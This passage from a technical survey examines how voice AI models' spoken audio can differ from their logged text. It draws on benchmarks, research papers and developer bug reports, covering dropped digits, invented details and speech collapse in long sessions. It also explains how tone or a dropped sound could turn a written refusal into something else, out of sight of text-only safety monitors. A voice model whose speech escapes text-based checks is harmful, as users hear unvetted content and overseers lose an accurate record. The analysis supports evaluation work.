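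Nine of the twelve models scored between 94.3 and 98.8 percent, with Qwen2.5-Omni the highest. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 scored 91.3 percent, SpeechGPT-2.0-preview 83.3 percent and Mimo-Audio-Instruct 31.6 percent. Mimo-Audio-Instruct had the highest score for safety and morality, 99.4 percent, but Li and colleagues graded that part of the benchmark on the text, and this model's text matched its audio least well.

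Mimo-Audio-Instruct's low consistency score does not mean that it wrote safe answers and spoke dangerous ones, because noise, silence and a completely different answer would all lower the score. Its audio scored 1.80 on an automatic measure of sound quality, while the other models scored between 2.45 and 3.49, so the recogniser may have mistranscribed speech that was hard to understand. Li and colleagues warn that transcription errors can contribute to low consistency. They also made every model choose its most probable token at each step. Mimo-Audio-Instruct might have done better with ordinary sampling, since Chen, He and colleagues had found that a lower sampling temperature could make their Talker fall silent.

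Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPEARBench*, used newer commercial models as well as open ones. Each model heard part of a real English conversation that ended in a question, and answered it. The researchers transcribed the answers with Whisper-large-v3 and Qwen3-ASR-0.6B and compared them with the text that each model supplied:

| Model | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-audio-1.5 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
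| Mini-Omni | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-native-audio | 7.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-realtime-2 | 14.9% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 19.4% | 7.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-live | 26.7% | 23.1% |
| Human speakers | 27.1% | 17.2% |

Thebaud and colleagues treat these figures as a measure of intelligibility, and conclude that generated speech is often easier to understand than human speech. But the figures would also rise if a clear voice said something other than the text. Comparing the two columns hints at which happened. A small spelling difference makes a whole word wrong but only a few characters, so it raises WER much more than CER. GPT-audio-1.5 fits this pattern, and some of its errors may be only punctuation or spelling, since the paper describes no normalisation. For Gemini-3.1-flash-live, the two rates are nearly equal, as they would be if whole words or phrases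 were missing or added. Its audio also scored well for quality, so poor intelligibility is probably not the cause.

The fault could still lie in the text rather than the speech. Bogavelli and colleagues tested the same Gemini model and treated it as one that gives developers no record of its intended words. If the text Google supplies is itself a transcription of the audio, the comparison is between two recognisers' transcripts, and a high WER could mean that one recogniser missed part of the answer. The benchmark's results for commercial models therefore show how well the supplied text matches the audio, which is useful to anyone who relies on that text, but they may not show how well the audio matches the models' internal text streams.

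*SpokenUS* (2026), by Lee, Pyo and colleagues, describes a model that plays the customer so that developers can test voice agents. The model writes each utterance in full before speaking it. The researchers compared it with five general-purpose models in the same role, on 100 customer goals, and transcribed the speech with Whisper-large-v3. SpokenUS had a WER of 11.4 percent, while the other models ranged from 10.5 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to 15.7 percent for InteractiveOmni-4B.

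Lee and colleagues conclude from these results that the general-purpose models' speech often deviates from their text. That is probably true, but the WER overstates how often. The same recogniser had a WER of 4.7 percent on 500 synthesised dialogues from the team's training data, so part of the models' 10 to 16 percent must also come from the recogniser's errors. The customers also had to give details such as names and phone numbers, which are hard to transcribe and can be written in different ways.

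Three models appear in more than one of these benchmarks. The table converts consistency into an error rate by subtracting it from 100 percent:

| Model | Li and colleagues | Thebaud and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.2% | 19.4% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2.1% | 7.9% | 15.1% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 5.6% | Not tested | 15.3% |

Qwen2.5-Omni's error rate varies by a factor of more than 16 across the three benchmarks. It is lower than Qwen3-Omni's in two of them but much higher in the third. All three teams used Whisper-large-v3 to recognise English, so the English recogniser cannot explain the reversal. The benchmarks differed in languages, topics, normalisation and sampling settings. A benchmark's scores are therefore useful for comparing models within it, but they are not general error rates.

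### Counting the errors that change the meaning

An average WER also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If 100 replies of 20 words each have a WER of 1 percent, the 20 errors could be one reply in which every word is wrong, or 20 replies that each lack one word. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) reports that Whisper-large-v2 had an average WER of 3.28 percent but a median of zero on a sample of 200 spoken exam questions, so at least half of the questions had no errors and the rest averaged more than 3.28 percent.

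For a safety claim, the important figure is the proportion of replies in which an error changes the meaning. Several researchers have tried to measure something closer to this, though mostly for recognisers transcribing people. The study of Spanish phone negotiation applies the WER formula to sums of money alone. Jiang and colleagues define a negation error rate, the percentage of consultations in which a medical finding is present in one text and denied in the other. With the loudest steady background noise, WER rose from 16.5 to 20.6 percent, while the negation error rate doubled from 19.1 to 39.7 percent.

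A tester could apply the negation measure to a model's text stream and a transcript of its speech, but transcription errors would set a floor here too. Even without added noise, Whisper's transcripts had at least one negation error in about a fifth of the consultations. The consultations averaged more than 11 minutes, so the floor would be lower for short replies, but a tester would still have to listen to the flagged cases to show that negation errors in the speech are rare.

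*SITAR* (2026) introduces a score for how much a transcription error distorts the situation that a speaker describes. In one test, deleting "not" from a passage about a flight gave a word error rate of 5.3 percent, whether the deletion changed the reason for a choice or the choice itself. BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, was above 0.96 out of 1 in both cases, so it barely reflected the reversal. The new score was correctly higher for the more serious error, at 0.71 against 0.68, but the difference is small and comes from a hand-picked example.

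The closest measure for generated speech is Speech Fidelity, from Bogavelli and colleagues. An audio model, Gemini 3 Flash, checks the audio of each turn and marks it as wrong if the voice garbles an important detail such as a confirmation code, a date or an amount. For models that take in and produce speech directly, between 97.7 and 99.6 percent of the rated turns were correct. The errors would have been serious for a caller. GPT-Realtime-1.5 left out the last digit of a ten-digit identification number, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live inserted the name "Pavel" in the middle of a visa petition number. One wrong character in a long reply hardly affects WER, and the caller cannot notice the error.

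For these models, no intended text is available, so the judge compares the audio with what the user said and the data the model looked up. This comparison can show whether the user heard the right number, but not whether a wrong digit was also in the model's text. The judge also skips turns that contain no such details, so it could miss a dropped "not" in a sentence of general advice.

Audio judges also need checking. On Speech Fidelity, the judge in *EVA-Bench* agreed with human linguists about as well as the linguists agreed with each other (0.78 and 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rated the pronunciation of names, numbers and similar details from 1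 to 5 and came within one point of the average human rating in only 66.5 percent of sessions. The human average was 4.71, so the judge must have given the lower rating in most of the larger disagreements. The tasks differed, though. The linguists and the judge in *EVA-Bench* answered a yes-or-no question about specific details, which is easier to agree on than a general rating.

For refusals, there seems to be no equivalent measure. A tester could build one by labelling the text and the audio of each reply separately and counting the replies in which only the text is a refusal. People would need to listen to the audio, at least in doubtful cases. "I can't help with that" becomes an offer of help if the voice drops the "t", and in many accents "can" and "can't" sound so similar that a recogniser could easily confuse them. To support a claim that fewer than one written refusal in 1,000 turns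 into something else when spoken, a tester would need about 3,000 written refusals with no mismatches. This is because, if the true rate of mismatches is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent written refusals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*.

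## How the spoken words come to differ from the text

An error rate measures how far speech and text differ, but it doesn't explain why. Researchers can examine both the text and the speech streams of an open model. For the commercial voices that most people use, the most detailed descriptions of single failures come from developers who compared a call with its log and posted the result on a support forum. Only some of these posts include a recording. OpenAI and Google do not publish how their live voice models turn text into sound, so the causes of failures inside them are unknown and the explanations below are guesses.

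### Skipped, repeated and replaced words

Numbers and spelled-out names cause many of the complaints. *Gpt-realtime 1.5*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes an assistant that read out a six-digit code over a phone-quality connection. The transcript gave the code as 100007, but the voice said 10007. In the same session, the voice read shorter numbers and numbers without repeated digits correctly.

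A run of identical digits is hard for any model that has to find its place in the text. After the second of four zeros, the recent speech sounds much as it does after the third, and a model that misjudges its place by one will drop or add a digit. A similar problem may explain why the countdown skipped numbers when the pauses were long, since a long silence separates the model from the last number it spoke.

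Digits also require more conversion into speech than ordinary words do. In *Issue with Mismatch Between Realtime Audio and Transcription Text*, a developer working in Japanese reports that the transcript gave a price of 11,000 yen but the voice said 111,000. Japanese counts in units of ten thousand, so 11,000 is read as "one ten-thousand, one thousand", while 111,000 is "eleven ten-thousands, one thousand". The voice may have read the first two digits as "eleven" and then added the wrong unit. The mistake recurred however often the developer asked. Prompting the model to write "11 thousand yen" helped somewhat, probably because part of the conversion was then already done in the text.

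*Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio skipping letters during "Spelling Out" tasks*, a post on the forum of the voice software company LiveKit, describes an assistant built on Google's live voice model that had to spell each caller's name back for confirmation. For "Thompson", the transcript contained all eight letters, but the voice sometimes left out both Os or rushed through letters until they were inaudible. The developer suspected that the audio stage was dropping tokens. But if Google makes the transcript by running a speech recogniser over the audio, the recogniser could have restored the missing letters of a familiar name. Either way, the caller is asked to approve a spelling that differs from the one on file, so their approval doesn't confirm the stored name.

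Sometimes the spoken word is different from the written one. The thread with the Japanese prices began with a vocabulary app that teaches "apple", "banana" and "orange" in turn. The learner was asked aloud to repeat "apple" while the text showed "banana". The voice may have been one word behind, or the app may have matched the text to the wrong piece of audio. A reply in the thread attributes the mismatch to errors by a separate speech recogniser. OpenAI does document such a recogniser and tells developers to treat its output as a "rough guide", but it transcribes the user's speech, not the assistant's.

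### Speech that continues after the text has ended

A text model stops when it predicts an end token. A model that generates text and speech in two streams has to predict one for each. The speech usually lags behind the text, so after the text ends, the software has to continue the audio until the speech stream predicts its own end token.

The speech stream can fail to end at the right moment. Suppose the model has generated speech for every written word and now gives the end token a probability of 2 percent in each frame. At 12.5 frames a second, the speech will continue for four seconds on average. During that time, the model has no unspoken text to follow and has to predict sound mainly from earlier sound, as the early speech-only models did.

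In *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, Ju-Chieh Chou and colleagues trained small models to continue three-second spoken prompts and found that the text could end while the speech went on. They therefore added 15 to the score of the speech end token whenever it was among the 150 most likely tokens during sampling. Under softmax, this multiplied the odds of stopping by e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, so the speech ended almost as soon as the end token entered the top 150.

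Chou and colleagues made this change because such artefacts would otherwise have dominated their results. This suggests that the problem was common, though they give no rate. The rule depends only on the rank of the end token, not on whether the voice has finished the text, so it could also cut a sentence short.

In the same experiments, the quality of the speech lagged behind that of the text during training. At intervals, the team measured the perplexity of the text stream and of a transcript of the speech. Perplexity is lower when a separate language model can predict the words more easily. The text reached a low perplexity early, and the speech improved more slowly before it largely caught up. One reason for the lag is that the text stream starts from a trained language model, whereas the speech part has to learn to voice what that model writes. In a fully trained model, the perplexity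 was still 45 for the text and 53 for the speech when the prompts came from the same collection as the training data. Perplexity does not measure whether the two streams match, but the results suggest that a partly trained model can write sentences that it cannot yet say properly, so a developer who reads only the text will overestimate the model's progress.

### An invented cancellation date

In the call about device-protection plans, the speech seems to have gone beyond the text. According to *Bug Report*, the assistant ran on gpt-realtime-2 through Microsoft's Azure service, inside an online survey for a research project. A participant asked for a plan and gave Germany as the country. The assistant correctly listed six plans for the EU. It should then have offered to check which one was suitable, but the voice instead offered to cancel a subscription and said the plan would work until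 7/21, an invented expiry date.

The log ended with "I", the first word of that offer, and the service sent no warning. The developer saw failures like this two or three times in about two weeks of testing.

The expected sentence also began with "I can", so the log ends close to where two plausible customer-service sentences diverge. The text stream may have stopped there while the speech continued. The model may also have written the whole cancellation sentence, and the service lost the rest before it reached the log. The report doesn't include enough information to tell whether the fault was in the model or the logging.

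An interruption is a more ordinary reason for missing text. Microsoft's *Realtime audio reference* explains that when an application cuts off a reply, the server deletes its transcript to keep words the user never heard out of the conversation history. An interruption does not explain this case, because the participant heard the whole sentence.

The developer asked OpenAI whether the text or the audio counts as the model's real answer, and how an application could detect when they differ. As of late August 2026, the company had not replied in the thread. OpenAI's *Realtime* reference states that audio output will always come with a transcript, but not that the transcript will be complete. For the successor model, gpt-realtime-2.1, OpenAI's *New Realtime models on the API* lists improvements in recognising letters and digits, handling silence and noise, and behaviour during interruptions.

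### The same speech in unrelated calls

Other developers have heard longer additions. In *Hallucination from Realtime audio API*, several report that an assistant suddenly said, "I just got promoted at work today. But it's bittersweet", and then that it wished its father were there to share the moment. In some calls it repeated the passage several times. Others heard a different speech, which included a sigh, about getting into an art program and leaving home. One developer who had logged every transcript found the art speech in none of them.

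A user of the model version that OpenAI released in June 2025 also reported the promotion speech, in *Creepy bug of Realtime API + Function Calling*. In *[BUG] Realtime API*, another developer reports that the speech interrupted a call to a car dealership in December 2025, while the assistant was waiting for data it had requested from another program. The developer had a recording of the speech, but the transcript did not contain it.

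Unrelated customers heard the same sentences, which chance cannot explain, so either the model must have learned them or the service must have inserted them. Users in the threads suspect that the sentences come from a script for testing how well the voice expresses emotion. If such a script was in the training recordings, the model might repeat it when the conversation gives it little to respond to. The dealership call fits this idea, as does a developer's claim that they could trigger the problem by staying silent while the assistant prompted them twice. OpenAI has not confirmed any of this in the threads.

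Program data in the text stream may be another trigger. In the first post in *Creepy bug of Realtime API + Function Calling*, the assistant was supposed to talk to the user and also send the application a command that set its emotion. Sometimes the contents of the command ended up in the text stream, and the voice then produced unrelated speech. In one session the audio contained more than twice as many words as the transcript, and in another the voice switched from Russian to Japanese. People rarely read program data aloud in recordings, so such text may give the voice almost no guidance. Leaked commands can't be the only cause, because other users in the thread heard extra speech without using commands.

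An OpenAI engineer replied in the thread that included the dealership call, asking for details by email but giving no explanation. That thread had begun with corrupted transcripts. In its ChatGPT release note of 7 June 2025, which Devicebase (2025) reproduces, OpenAI acknowledged a related problem and described rare hallucinations in which the voice makes sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. The company wrote that it was investigating.

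### Loss of agreement in long conversations

Forum posts cannot show how often failures occur or when they begin. A controlled study of open models gives a clearer picture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, tested Moshi, PersonaPlex, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Raon-SpeechChat, a model from the game company Krafton. Each model held 90 simulated conversations in English, planned to last ten minutes, on everyday topics such as houseplants and cooking. A language model with a synthetic voice played the user and responded to a recogniser's transcript of what the model had said. For each minute, the team compared the text stream with a transcript of the speech. The table gives the WER, with the number of conversations behind each figure in brackets:

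| Minute | Moshi | PersonaPlex | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Raon-SpeechChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% (89) | 5.8% (90) | 2.4% (88) | 10.1% (90) |
| 5th | 1.8% (86) | 9.4% (90) | 10.1% (82) | 10.3% (84) |
| 8th | 1.8% (70) | 24.3% (78) | 11.0% (63) | 16.4% (81) |
| 9th | 6.4% (17) | 32.8% (66) | 12.3% (46) | 53.6% (75) |
| 10th | Too few | 97.9% (37) | 15.5% (23) | 98.7% (64) |

The later figures come from fewer conversations because the simulation ended after a model failed to answer three times in a row, and a minute counted only if the model wrote at least 25 words in it. Moshi stopped answering before the ten minutes were over in almost every conversation.

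For eight minutes, Moshi said almost exactly what it wrote, while an automated judge's rating of its answers fell from 4.8 to 3.7 out of 5. In one reply, it repeated "I've got a few things" over and over. Text and speech can therefore agree even when both are getting worse. PersonaPlex has the same architecture as Moshi and the same four-minute limit on how much of the conversation it can use, yet its speech began to differ from its text at about the fourth minute, so neither the architecture nor the limit can fully explain the difference.

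Kim and colleagues give selected examples of the mismatches but do not count how many involved garbled sound and how many involved other intelligible words. In PersonaPlex, pronunciation breaks down, while in MiniCPM-o 4.5, the text runs further and further ahead of the voice. MiniCPM-o 4.5 can write up to 20 text tokens for each second of audio, about six times as many as English speech needs, so many of the missing words may not have been spoken yet. The team removed long unspoken endings from the text before calculating the word error rate, which makes the figures fairer but can also hide real omissions.

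Raon-SpeechChat's speech can be garbled and can also contain different words from its text. About six minutes into one conversation, the model wrote that the picnic invitations had gone out and that it would confirm with Sarah. A speech recogniser's transcript of the part about Sarah included "Al can use Sparta the base expense". Three minutes later, the model wrote nine words of encouragement, but the transcript contained only "Watch". The next reply was transcribed as "Shyash sh". The speech about Sarah may also have been less clear than its transcript suggests, since recognisers can output words that weren't spoken.

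The error rates of about 98 percent in the final minute mostly reflect nonsense, whether garbled or fluent, rather than a coherent answer that differs from the text. The judge rated transcripts of the speech, not the text stream, so the ratings would have stayed high if the voices had been giving sensible answers in other words. They fell to 1.08 for PersonaPlex and 1.03 for Raon-SpeechChat, close to the lowest score, which the judge gave when almost nothing meaningful was left.

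The simulated user never interrupted, which is unusual in conversation. When Kim and colleagues replaced it with OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, which did interrupt, PersonaPlex and MiniCPM-o 4.5 deteriorated in much the same ways as before. This test was smaller, with 30 conversations for each model, and left out Raon-SpeechChat.

### Teaching a model to behave as it does in short conversations

Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by using each model as its own teacher, a method called self-distillation. The teacher was an unchanged copy that held a conversation in segments of 90 to 150 seconds. After each segment it started afresh, with a written summary of the conversation so far. The student was a second copy that received the whole conversation, usually about nine minutes, without breaks or summaries. Training adjusted a small set of added weights, about 0.1 percent of the size of the main network,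 to make the student's predictions match the teacher's. The loss had three equally weighted terms:

L = KL(text content) + KL(control) + D(hidden states)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The team calculated it separately for ordinary text tokens and for tokens that control when the model speaks. D is the squared difference between the vectors that the student and teacher pass to the part of the model that generates audio, relative to the size of the teacher's vector. D bears most directly on how well the speech matches the text. When the team left D out for PersonaPlex, the WER after 18 to 20 minutes was 19.8 percent instead of 12.8 percent.

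The second part of the remedy changed what the model keeps in its context. It retained about ten seconds of recent conversation in full, and condensed each earlier second into a single learned token. The table compares the resulting word error rates:

| Model and period | Original | Self-distillation only | Self-distillation and compressed context |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex, 8–10 minutes | 44.3% | 8.9% | 13.3% |
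| PersonaPlex, 18–20 minutes | Not tested | 98.3% | 12.8% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, 8–10 minutes | 13.6% | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, 18–20 minutes | Not tested | 88.7% | 5.8% |
| Raon-SpeechChat, 8–10 minutes | 70.5% | 22.1% | 15.3% |
| Raon-SpeechChat, 18–20 minutes | Not tested | 99.6% | 44.3% |

Self-distillation alone worked for about as long as the training conversations lasted, and then the speech collapsed. With the compressed context, PersonaPlex stayed stable for 20 minutes, but Raon-SpeechChat still got much worse. The low figure for MiniCPM-o 4.5 covers only the 23 percent of conversations still running at that point. The rest had ended because the model stopped answering.

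Much of the improvement seems to come from removing older context. In a test without training, Kim and colleagues deleted everything older than about ten seconds except the opening instructions and, for some models, the first few frames. After 8 to 10 minutes, PersonaPlex's WER was 5.8 percent, lower than with the full remedy, and Raon-SpeechChat's was 13.5 percent. The accumulated conversation therefore appears to disturb the speech of these two models. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, deletion raised the WER to 20.4 percent, so something else must also be going wrong in that model.

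With compressed context, MiniCPM-o 4.5 correctly recalled a fact it had heard ten minutes earlier 46 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the original model. Restarting the model with a summary, as the teacher did, may be a simpler option for long calls. The teacher's conversations had a WER of 4.1 to 10.5 percent after 8 to 10 minutes, depending on the model. But the team regenerated segments in which the teacher failed to answer or kept repeating itself, so a live system would probably do somewhat worse.

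### Errors that listeners notice and errors they believe

Any listener can tell that "Shyash sh" is not an answer. A listener may also recognise fluent speech as a fault if it is unrelated to the conversation. When the assistant at the car dealership finished talking about its promotion, the caller said that this was weird.

Added speech is harder to notice when it is fluent and suits the conversation. In *Losing the plot*, 0x4d44 describes practising Spanish with ChatGPT's voice mode, which made up short stories and asked questions about them. One day, the voice added to several stories a sentence about a man photographing flowers, trees and people walking their dogs. Nothing in its sound or subject seemed out of place, so the writer took it for part of the plot and got the questions wrong. The writer learned that the sentence did not belong there only after reading the transcript at home.

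A wrong detail can be just as hard to catch. Someone who writes down 10007 has no reason to doubt the code, whereas someone listening to Raon-SpeechChat's last minute would hang up or ask it to repeat itself. The invented cancellation is also plausible, because assistants that sell protection plans often deal with cancellations and expiry dates, and a customer who had a subscription could have believed it.

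## What the voice conveys beyond the words

Even when the voice says exactly what the text contains, stress, tone and timing can change what the listener understands.

### The same words with a different meaning

Suppose a user asks an assistant to read out a witness's statement, and the text contains "I didn't say he stole it". What the witness denies depends on which word the voice stresses:

| Stressed word | What the listener is likely to infer |
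|---|---|
| I | Somebody else said it |
| say | The witness hinted at it or wrote it down |
| he | Another person stole it |
| stole | He borrowed it or bought it |
| it | He stole something else |

Tone of voice can reverse the meaning of a model's words. If a user says they have told a friend about their drinking and the model replies, "Well done, that must have taken courage", the reply is encouraging in a warm voice but mocking if the "well done" is flat and drawn out. Sarcasm can also make a harmful reply harmless. If a user plans to drive home after six beers and the model replies, "Brilliant idea", a text filter should flag the reply, although a clearly sarcastic voice would make it a warning.

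Tone can weaken a refusal as well. "I really shouldn't tell you that" sounds final in a firm voice. With a laugh or a long hesitation, it suggests that the assistant might give in, and the user may ask again. A test that grades only the text would count both as refusals.

### How much the text leaves out

Data rates roughly indicate how much room the audio has for such differences. Mimi, Moshi's codec, uses 1,100 bits a second (12.5 frames a second × 8 tokens × 11 bits, since each token is one of 2,048 codebook entries).

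Défossez and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both put speech at three to four text tokens a second. Moshi's text vocabulary has 32,000 entries, or about 15 bits per token, so the words use

(3 to 4) × 15 = 45 to 60 bits per second

The audio therefore has about 20 times the capacity of the words. The difference of more than 1,000 bits a second is an upper bound on what the voice could add. The comparison with GLM-4-Voice's tokeniser suggested that most of these bits describe the speaker's voice and the sound quality, not meaning. A speaker's voice hardly changes during a call, so the listener learns little new from it after the first few seconds, but the codec encodes it again in every frame.

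Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, estimated how much of the audio's extra information concerns meaning. For a property *Y* of a sentence, such as whether it is sarcastic, they calculated what the audio *A* reveals beyond the text *T*:

MI(*Y*; *A* | *T*) = MI(*Y*; *A*) − MI(*Y*; *T*), where MI(*Y*; *X*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*)

H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains once the audio or text is known. The team estimated the remaining uncertainty by training classifiers to predict the property and measuring their cross-entropy. The text classifiers were versions of GPT-2, and the best audio classifiers used Whisper's audio encoder.

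| Property | Test material | Extra information from the audio, per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 690 lines from television comedies, half of them sarcastic | 0.20 bits |
| Emotion, in ten categories | Podcasts | 0.46 bits |
| Whether the sentence is a question | Podcasts, with punctuation removed from the transcripts | 0.38 bits |

For sarcasm and emotion, the audio was more than ten times as informative as the text. For questions it was only 2.4 times as informative, because English word order often identifies a question. The amount of information involved is tiny compared with the codec's capacity. Mimi uses 3,300 bits for a three-second sentence, while recording whether the sentence is sarcastic takes at most one bit, even though sarcasm can reverse its meaning.

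The estimates are rough. Even the audio removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about sarcasm and emotion. The classifiers received one sentence at a time, although Yadavalli and colleagues note that earlier sentences help identify sarcasm. GPT-2 is also weak by current standards, so a better model might extract more information from the text.

### Where the tone comes from

Moshi predicts its audio from its text and from the conversation so far, including the user's voice. Moshi also learned from its training data to vary its tone independently of its words. Défossez and colleagues generated conversations in which the user asks for a particular voice, such as an angry one or a pirate's, and they paired the voices with topics at random. They synthesised Moshi's side in the voice of one actor, who had recorded monologues in more than 70 speaking styles, so an angry reply and a calm one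 could have the same text.

The text stream can record almost none of the difference. Punctuation captures a little; a question mark, for example, implies a rising voice. Moshi's padding also shows when each word starts, so the raw stream preserves pauses and pace, but testers remove the padding before they compare texts. Nothing in the stream represents pitch, loudness or the quality of the voice. The user's request for an angry voice is also missing, because Moshi writes no text for what the user says.

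In *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a simple classifier to look for information about emotion inside a speech model. With only the vectors for the text tokens, the classifier identified the emotion 18.1 percent of the time, which they describe as nearly random. With the language model's hidden states, it was right 41.4 percent of the time. The model therefore has information about tone that its written words do not contain. This weakens the Qwen team's argument that text tokens hold effectively the same information as hidden states. However, a Talker processes whole sentences, so it may recover some of the tone from the words in context.

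When Wang and colleagues added the hidden states directly to the input of the speech module, the word error rate rose from 3.6 to 8.3 percent, while an automated judge's overall rating hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.20 out of 5. Their system, SASLM, compresses each hidden state into a vector and penalises the amount of information the vector keeps, in order to retain the tone and discard wording that the text tokens already supply. This version had a word error rate of 4.7 percent and a rating of 4.31. Without access to the sound of the user's voice, its rating fell to 4.21, so some of what makes a delivery suitable seems to come from how the user speaks.

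### Writing the tone into the text

Some speech models, including EMOVA and LUCY, generate emotion labels with their text to guide the audio. A log that includes these labels records the intended emotion, though the voice may not express it.

Wang and colleagues compared EMOVA with other models on EchoMind, a set of English conversations that call for empathy. Their measure of emotional alignment uses the classifier emotion2vec to check whether the emotion in the voice is consistent with the emotion of the text:

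| System | Source of the tone | Emotional alignment | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | No explicit label | 23.8% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | No explicit label | 25.0% | 2.8% |
| EMOVA | Emotion label written by the model | 30.6% | 10.1% |
| SASLM | Vector derived from hidden states | 35.6% | 4.6% |
| CosyVoice2, a synthesiser | Correct style description supplied | 39.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini-TTS, a synthesiser | Correct style description supplied | 45.0% | 7.6% |

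EMOVA did better than the models without labels, but it also differs from them in size and training, so the label may not be the reason. Even synthesisers given the correct description scored below 50 percent. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the classifier, so EMOVA's score does not mean that its voice failed to match the label in 69 percent of replies. Getting the words right is a separate problem from conveying the emotion. Qwen3-Omni had the lowest word error rate in the table but nearly the worst emotional alignment.

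In *LUCY* (2025), the same kind of classifier checked replies whose emotion had to suit both the user's words and voice. LUCY's voice matched the intended emotion in about 80 percent of neutral replies but did poorly on disgust, which is rare in the training data. *PromptTTSD* (2026) presents a newer synthesiser that follows free-form descriptions of how each line of a dialogue should sound. Gemini judged that 85.7 percent of the synthesiser's lines matched their descriptions. Each judgement was yes or no, so this figure cannot be compared with the alignment scores.

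A model can also state the required style correctly and then not use it. In *Style Amnesia*, Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025) told five speech models to keep one style, such as a sad tone, an Indian English accent or a fast pace, for a whole conversation. Each model held 1,000 four-reply conversations, covering ten styles and 100 topics. When the required style was sadness, the share of replies in that style fell between the first reply and the next three by an average of 65.3 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 26.7 for GPT-4o and 21.3 for Gemini Live.

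The models still retained the instruction. When the team asked GPT-4o mini before each later reply what style it was supposed to use, it answered correctly every time for sadness. Having to answer also reduced the drop to 30.3 points for GPT-4o mini and 14.9 for GPT-4o, but only to 17.3 for Gemini Live. Restating the style in words therefore made the voice more likely to follow it but did not guarantee that it would. For comparison, the team built a pipeline whose synthesiser received the instruction again for every reply, and its drop on emotions was at most 3 points.

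### How well the voice suits the reply

The benchmark TELEVAL tests whether a model chooses a suitable tone without being told. Li and colleagues had people label the emotions that would suit each reply, then used emotion2vec to estimate the probability of each emotion in the model's audio. Each reply's score is the highest probability among the suitable emotions. "Neutral" counts only if it dominates the human labels, since otherwise a flat voice would often score well.

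Average scores ranged from 23.7 percent for Baichuan-Omni-1.5 to 51.7 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni. GPT-4o Audio scored 24.1 percent, although its speech matched its text 98.1 percent of the time. (The scores are average probabilities, so this does not mean that 24.1 percent of its replies had the right tone.)

The empathy in a model's text was a poor predictor of the empathy in its voice. When the user's words gave some clue to their feelings, MiniCPM-o 2.6 ranked third of the twelve models for empathy in its text but seventh for empathy in its voice. Freeze-Omni ranked ninth for its text and fourth for its voice.

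*VStyle* (Zhan, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 1,523 spoken prompts in English and Chinese. Some prompts asked for a particular pitch, emotion or character, while others came from a distressed or excited user and left the tone to the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the replies in stages. A reply with the wrong content scored 1, one that ignored the style scored 2, and one that partly followed it scored 3. A reply in the right style scored 4 or 5, depending on how natural it sounded.

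GPT-4o was best in English, with an average of 4.05, and ByteDance's Doubao was best in Chinese, with 4.10. The four open models averaged between 2.25 and 3.11. GPT-4o scored at least 4.5 on every kind of emotional conversation in English, but only 3.27 when it had to control several features of its voice at once. The commercial models of 2025 could therefore often produce a suitable tone. The staged scale separates replies with the wrong words from those with only the wrong tone, but the published averages combine the two.

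Other researchers keep the words constant, so only the delivery can vary. In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (2025), the user asks the model to say a sentence and then to repeat it in a particular style. *StyleBench* (2026) uses conversations in which the user asks for a style and then for more or less of it, while the text of the answer stays the same.

People find tone hard to judge too. Zhan and colleagues asked five trained raters to score about half of the prompts. In English, the correlation between raters averaged 0.79, and the correlation between Gemini and the raters' mean was 0.77. Lin and colleagues had three people check each of 720 clips. Their automatic judge of accent agreed well with the majority (0.81 on Cohen's kappa), but their judge of emotion, a version of emotion2vec, reached only 0.48. They report that people agree with each other about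 as well in common collections of emotional speech. Some replies may therefore have no single correct label for tone.

The raters in both studies judged whether a voice fitted a style. They did not report what they thought a reply meant when its tone and words conflicted, so the results don't show whether an amused refusal would encourage a user to ask again. Researchers could test this directly by playing the same written refusal in several tones and asking listeners whether the assistant might still help.

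### Changes of voice and sounds without words

The speaker's identity is also missing from the text. A model that can generate many voices could switch to another one, including an imitation of the user's, without changing the transcript. OpenAI uses a separate classifier to detect such changes. Défossez and colleagues instead gave Moshi the same voice throughout its final stage of training and varied the user's voice at random. They report that Moshi then almost always kept its own voice, with no further control during a conversation. This training makes a switch less likely but not impossible, and PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat show that a voice can still deteriorate over a long session.

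Laughs, sighs and background noises usually have no matching text. Moshi's training text came from Whisper, which mainly transcribes words. If Whisper left out a laugh in a recording, Moshi would have learned to produce the sound while its text stream contained only padding. Padding also fills the text stream when Moshi is silent, so a laugh, a sigh and a pause could look the same in a text log. This matters most when a model refuses a request, because a laugh could change how seriously the user takes the refusal.

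The reverse can also happen. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini sometimes returned a complete transcript without any speech. They tried up to three times in such cases, and a few still failed.

### When the words are enough

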